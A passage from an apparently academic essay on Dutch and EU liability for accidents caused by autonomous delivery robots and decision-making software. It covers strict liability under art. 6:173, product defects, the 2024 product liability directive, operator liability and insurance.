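The choice between the two readings matters in the third row, which may well cover the pedestrian's case, since nobody made an identifiable mistake. The slides include both readings but don't indicate which one is correct.

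The state-of-the-art reading fits the article better. A robot that works as well as any robot can is like the pistol with a working safety catch, which is dangerous but has nothing wrong with it. The *gardien* reading also resembles the rule on animals more than the rule on things. Under art. 6:179 a court supposes that the possessor controlled the animal's behaviour, but under art. 6:173 it supposes only that the possessor knew of the danger. If the danger arose at the moment of the swerve, knowing about it would not have let the shop stop the robot, and the "unless" clause would free the shop from liability. To reach the *gardien* result, a court would have to hold that the danger was already in the software when the robot left the shop. The words "requirements that one may set" leave room for this, but it goes further than the examples in the parliamentary debates.

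### Where the two approaches meet

The state-of-the-art reading brings strict liability very close to negligence. Tjong Tjin Tai's diagrams place "utmost care", with a question mark, between the person and the robot, and "active and abnormal" between the robot and the effect. For algorithms, he used "duty of care" and "defect" in the same positions. A court applying a strict duty of care would consider whether the people behind the system did nearly everything they could, while a court applying a strict test for defects would consider whether the system was nearly as good as it could be. In both cases, it would look at the training, the tests, the sensors and the speed limit.

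De Bruin reports, for example, that Tjong Tjin Tai and Boesten would expect the driver of an autonomous car to actively check for updates and install them. A driver who did not would be careless. On the same facts, the victim could instead claim under art. 6:173 that a car with outdated software does not meet the requirements.

A difference remains when someone else made the mistake. If the software firm tested too little and the shop could not have known, the shop was not careless, but its robot was still defective. The pedestrian may also find it easier to prove her case. Hartlief notes that, under the related rule on buildings, a court can infer a defect from the collapse itself. If a court made the same inference from an unexplained swerve, she would not need to find the error in the code, and the two readings would differ much less in practice.

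The bank's customer cannot use either reading, because the program is not a thing. Tjong Tjin Tai asked whether "active and abnormal" could also serve as a test for algorithms that infringe someone's rights. The test is better suited to a robot that swerves than to a program that makes decisions. A fraud program that blocks one honest payment in a thousand is working normally when it does so, and the customer would have to explain why blocking his payment was abnormal.

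## Who should bear the risk, and who can insure it

Even if the pedestrian can show that the robot was defective, she still has to decide whom to sue, and a judgment against somebody who cannot pay is worth little to her.

When the shop owns the robot, several possible defendants are the same company. They are separate if the shop leases the robot from another company, and a manufacturer built it using the software firm's program, which the firm still updates. The leasing company is then the possessor, the shop is the business user and the manufacturer is the producer. European reform proposals add the operator, the person who controls the risk of running a system and benefits from it.

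### Why Dutch law starts with the possessor

Aantjes writes in *Een aardverschuiving in aansprakelijkheidsland* that the legislature made the possessor liable because he is usually easy to trace and usually takes out insurance. Neither reason has to do with blame. Kolder (2018) adds in *Aansprakelijkheid van de bedrijfsmatige gebruiker* that insurers need to know who is liable to set their premiums.

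A case about a hammock illustrates how much insurance can matter. A woman had tied her hammock to a brick pillar in her garden, and the pillar broke and fell on her. She sued her husband as co-possessor of the pillar, although he had no more control over it than she did. Aantjes has no doubt that his liability insurance, which might cover the claim, played a part in the lawsuit. In 2010 the Supreme Court held that she could claim under the strict rule for buildings but had to bear her own share of the damage.

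The reasons for holding the possessor liable are weaker when a shop leases the robot. A passer-by may see the shop's name on it but not the leasing company's, and the leasing company does not decide where it drives. Art. 6:181 therefore makes the shop liable instead of the leasing company, so the pedestrian must sue the shop.

She cannot choose to sue the leasing company under the same rule. The Supreme Court held in its judgment about the horse Loretta that the business user is liable instead of the possessor. Kolder argues that this also applies to movable things.

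Both Aantjes and Kolder treat control as the main test of who is using a thing. With a robot, control is divided between the shop, which chooses the route and the hours, and the software firm, which determines how the robot moves and can change that overnight. It can also be unclear whether the user is a business and therefore liable in the owner's place. Kolder gives the example of a horse that injures a spectator after a carnival association borrows it from a private owner for a parade. The same problem would arise if the association borrowed a robot to carry drinks.

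### When the producer is liable instead

Under the second paragraph of art. 6:173, if the thing falls short because of a defect covered by product liability, the possessor is not strictly liable for the damage that product liability covers. This exemption also protects a business user. It does not apply when the defect probably arose after the producer put the product into circulation, or when the claim is for property damage below the €500 threshold for product liability. Hopman notes that most defects under art. 6:173 are also product defects, except those caused by poor maintenance. He therefore sees only a limited role for the article in claims about motor vehicles.

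The pedestrian loses much of what she seemed to gain from strict liability. If the steering error was in the software from the start, she has to sue the producer. If it arose seconds before the accident, the "unless" clause may protect the shop. The shop remains strictly liable mainly for defects that arose in between, such as a wheel that cracked against a kerb the week before the accident or a faulty update that arrived the night before it.

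As worded, the exemption does not depend on whether the producer pays. If the producer is bankrupt or has a good defence, the pedestrian still cannot claim from the shop under art. 6:173, and has to prove negligence. But the exemption requires a product defect, so if the robot was as safe as the public could expect and swerved anyway, the shop would still be liable on the *gardien* reading of the article.

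### What makes a product defective

A product is defective under art. 6:186 if it does not offer the safety that people may expect, taking into account how the producer presented it, its expected use and when it came onto the market. The victim must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them.

Tjong Tjin Tai listed three kinds of defect in his lecture slides. With a manufacturing defect, one robot differs from its design, for example because a worker fitted the camera badly. With an information defect, the manual leaves out something the user needs to know, for example that the robot does not detect glass doors. A design defect affects the whole series. Hopman, following the American tort scholar Mark Geistfeld, classes software errors as design defects because every copy of the program contains them.

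The slides also quote the defence in art. 6:185, paragraph 1(e). The producer is not liable if the scientific and technical knowledge available when it put the product into circulation made it impossible to discover the defect. The test is objective. If researchers had already published an accessible article on how wet tiles confuse this type of sensor, the producer could not use this defence even if its engineers had not read the article. If nobody could have discovered the problem, the producer is not liable, and the second paragraph of art. 6:173 can still protect the shop, in which case nobody is strictly liable even though the robot was defective.

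Tjong Tjin Tai and Boesten expected few difficulties with manufacturing defects. According to Hopman, they reasoned that a faulty sensor or camera is simply a defect. He considers this too hasty, because a crash can destroy the evidence and a car with perfect hardware can crash because its software misread the road. The victim has to rule out a software error of this kind before a court will infer a manufacturing defect. A delivery robot that hits someone at walking pace will probably survive the accident, so the evidence is less likely to be lost.

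Tjong Tjin Tai and Boesten suggested that a self-driving car might have a design defect if it causes an accident that a human driver could and should have prevented. Hopman thinks no producer can meet this standard, because even a much safer car will have some accidents that a reasonable driver would have avoided. He also rejects comparing the car's algorithm with the best one available, because every other algorithm would then be defective. Allowing algorithms to perform a fixed percentage below some reference algorithm doesn't work for him either, because the limit would be arbitrary.

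Hopman prefers to ask whether the producer could have chosen a reasonable alternative design. Software that has learned to drive has no written rules for an expert to correct, so a court would have to examine the training data and whether the system had driven enough representative kilometres. He accepts that this would require expensive experts and that the producer holds most of the evidence.

The human-driver test is much easier for a victim to meet, since a video of the swerve might be enough. Hopman's objection is strong if calling a car defective means that its maker designed it badly, but weaker if the purpose is to decide who pays for the remaining accidents, because the producer can include their expected cost in the price.

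His doubts about Dutch law mainly concern people in other vehicles. He expects courts or a small amendment to preserve the protection that art. 185 of the Road Traffic Act gives pedestrians and cyclists. Tjong Tjin Tai and Boesten would go further and give owners of autonomous cars less room to plead force majeure, because the technology can do more than a human driver. If the Act does not cover a pavement robot, however, the pedestrian has to prove a defect, much as Hopman's motorists do.

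### The new European rules

The European Union has since revised product liability in Directive 2024/2853. The new rules cover products that come onto the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and the Netherlands has until that date to adapt arts. 6:185 to 6:193. The old rules still apply to earlier products, so they would govern an accident in 2030 with a robot sold in November 2026. If a member state misses the deadline, a victim cannot rely on the directive directly against a company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

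Software now counts as a product, whether it comes inside a robot or runs in the cloud. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The pedestrian could therefore sue both the robot's manufacturer and the software firm, as the maker of a defective component. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects that arise after the sale from updates under their control, or from a failure to provide updates needed for safety. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning.

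The directive also makes proof easier. Once the pedestrian has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the robot's logs. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the robot was defective. The court must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage, though the parties would probably dispute whether a swerve counts as an obvious malfunction. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the pedestrian only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

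This answers many of the objections Hopman raised in 2022, at least for claims against producers. It keeps the state-of-the-art defence, although the manufacturer must now also take account of knowledge that became available while it still controlled the product. Member states may restrict the defence further under certain conditions.

Tjong Tjin Tai wrote in 2016 that bringing software under product liability would require a change in the law, and the EU has now made that change. The directive also uses presumptions of proof, which he had suggested for the duty of care. But his view that the Civil Code already contained the elements of an acceptable regime is harder to maintain for producers, since the EU legislature considered the old rules inadequate. The directive does not change art. 6:162 or the requirement that a thing be tangible, so it does not affect his arguments about those.

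The directive does not help the bank's customer either, because it covers injury, damage to property and the loss of data that the victim does not use professionally, but not purely financial loss. Treating the program as a thing under art. 6:173 would not help, because, as Aantjes explains, lawyers infer from the article's wording that it excludes such loss too. Tjong Tjin Tai's criticism of the weaker protection against purely financial loss therefore still applies.

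The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it expected no agreement. Dutch judges therefore have to rely on their own rules of evidence in a negligence claim against the shop or the bank, which increases the importance of Tjong Tjin Tai's suggestion that they use presumptions.

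### Liability for the operator

In points 9 to 12 of its 2019 report, the European Commission's Expert Group proposed that operators be strictly liable for some technologies, mainly those that can cause significant harm in public places. It mentioned delivery robots as candidates if they are heavy and fast enough. The victim would not have to prove a defect.

There can be more than one operator. In the leased-robot example, the shop is what the group calls the frontend operator, because it decides to use the robot and benefits from it. The software firm is the backend operator if it continuously determines the robot's features and provides essential support. The group would place liability on whichever has more control over the risk. That is sensible in principle, but the pedestrian may not know which of them has more control when she has to decide whom to sue.

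The new directive only partly follows the group's proposals on producers (points 13 to 15). It makes producers liable for later defects while they control updates, as the group proposed, but does not abolish the state-of-the-art defence for these technologies, as the group advised. It also does not fully reverse the burden of proof where a defect is disproportionately difficult to establish, although its presumptions partly shift that burden.

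The table compares the possible defendants in the leased-robot example. The assessments are illustrations.

| Defendant | Can the pedestrian find them? | Do they control the risk? | How do they profit? | Can they insure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possessor: the leasing company | Not easily | Only by choosing the robot and the customer | Rent | Yes, for a whole fleet |
| Business user: the shop | Yes, if its name is on the robot | Route, hours, upkeep, supervision | Deliveries | Yes, if its business policy covers robots |
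| Operator: the shop or the software firm | Only once it is clear who has more control | Yes, by definition | Deliveries or fees | Yes, but they must know beforehand who is liable |
| Producer: the manufacturer, and the software firm under the new directive | Usually, from the product or the shop | Design, training, tests, updates | Sales and subscriptions | Yes, but one error can lead to many claims |

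The shop is the best party for the pedestrian to claim against first, but the software firm is better able to prevent another swerve. The law can serve both compensation and prevention if the shop pays the pedestrian and then recovers the money from the firm.

In his lecture slides, Tjong Tjin Tai does not rank these defendants. He gives supervision and care as his reasons and does not mention profit or insurance. His positions with Boesten would make it easier to sue the owner, the possessor and the producer. They wanted to be stricter with car owners because the technology can do more, which is an argument about control over the risk.

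### Insurance

Motor insurance is the obvious model. Car owners must insure against liability, and victims can claim directly from the insurer, so compensation depends much less on whether the owner has money. But EU law requires this insurance only for vehicles that can go faster than 25 km/h, or that weigh more than 25 kg and can go faster than 14 km/h. A robot limited to walking pace is below both speed thresholds, though member states may require more. Faure and Li (2022) report that the European Parliament also wanted compulsory liability insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems.

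Liability insurance pays only if the insured person is liable, so it does not solve the pedestrian's problem of proof. Direct insurance can avoid this problem because the insurer pays for the damage whether or not anyone is liable. In *Naar een toekomstbestendig compensatiesysteem voor verkeersongevallen* (2020), van Wees and Akkermans write that interest in this kind of traffic insurance is growing. They cite a 2018 British law that in effect created such insurance for self-driving cars. Under that law, the insurer pays the victim first and can then claim from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

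Dutch insurers planned a much smaller step, called *WA-direct*. Drivers would claim for damage to their cars from their own insurer, which would then recover the money from the other driver's insurer. The plan excluded personal injury. The other driver still had to be liable, so the plan would have changed who handled a claim but not who was entitled to compensation. The Dutch insurers' association had been cautious from the start. After a debate with its members in late 2016, it called its paper *Technologische ontwikkelingen en aansprakelijkheid* a first exploration and said many questions could not yet be answered.

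Van Wees and Akkermans give another reason for direct insurance. Research has found that claiming compensation can itself harm victims' wellbeing and recovery, partly because it sets the parties against each other. Direct insurance could reduce this harm, but only if insurers do not treat their own customers as opponents. Van Wees and Akkermans also expect safer cars to weaken the objection that full compensation costs too much. They cite a Bank of England estimate that total motor insurance premiums will fall by 20% by 2040. Hopman wants compulsory direct insurance for possessors of autonomous vehicles, combined with strict liability for AI.

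Strict liability may also make insurance more expensive. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, describes the usual argument for making companies that distribute AI commercially strictly liable. On this argument, victims can rarely prove negligence or a defect because AI decisions are opaque. Strict liability would make companies bear the full cost of injuries, so they would take reasonable precautions, and their insurance would compensate the victims. Geistfeld objects that this leaves out the increased cost of insurance, which could make strict liability harm the people it is meant to protect.

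His argument is stronger for the software firm than for the shop. Suppose 10,000 robots use the firm's program and each injures someone once in fifty years on average. Insurers can expect about 200 claims a year and set a premium accordingly. But if a faulty update makes one robot in twenty hit someone on the same day, 500 claims arise at once. The firm's insurer has to pay all of them, while an insurer that covers a few of the shops pays only a few. Insurers may therefore charge the firm much more, limit its cover or refuse to insure it.

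That is a reason to let the victim claim from the shop first, as art. 6:181 does, but it does not help the victim if the shop is not covered. A florist with one slow robot may have a policy that excludes it, or no policy at all. If Dutch law does not require the florist to insure the robot, a pedestrian with a serious injury could win in court and still receive very little.
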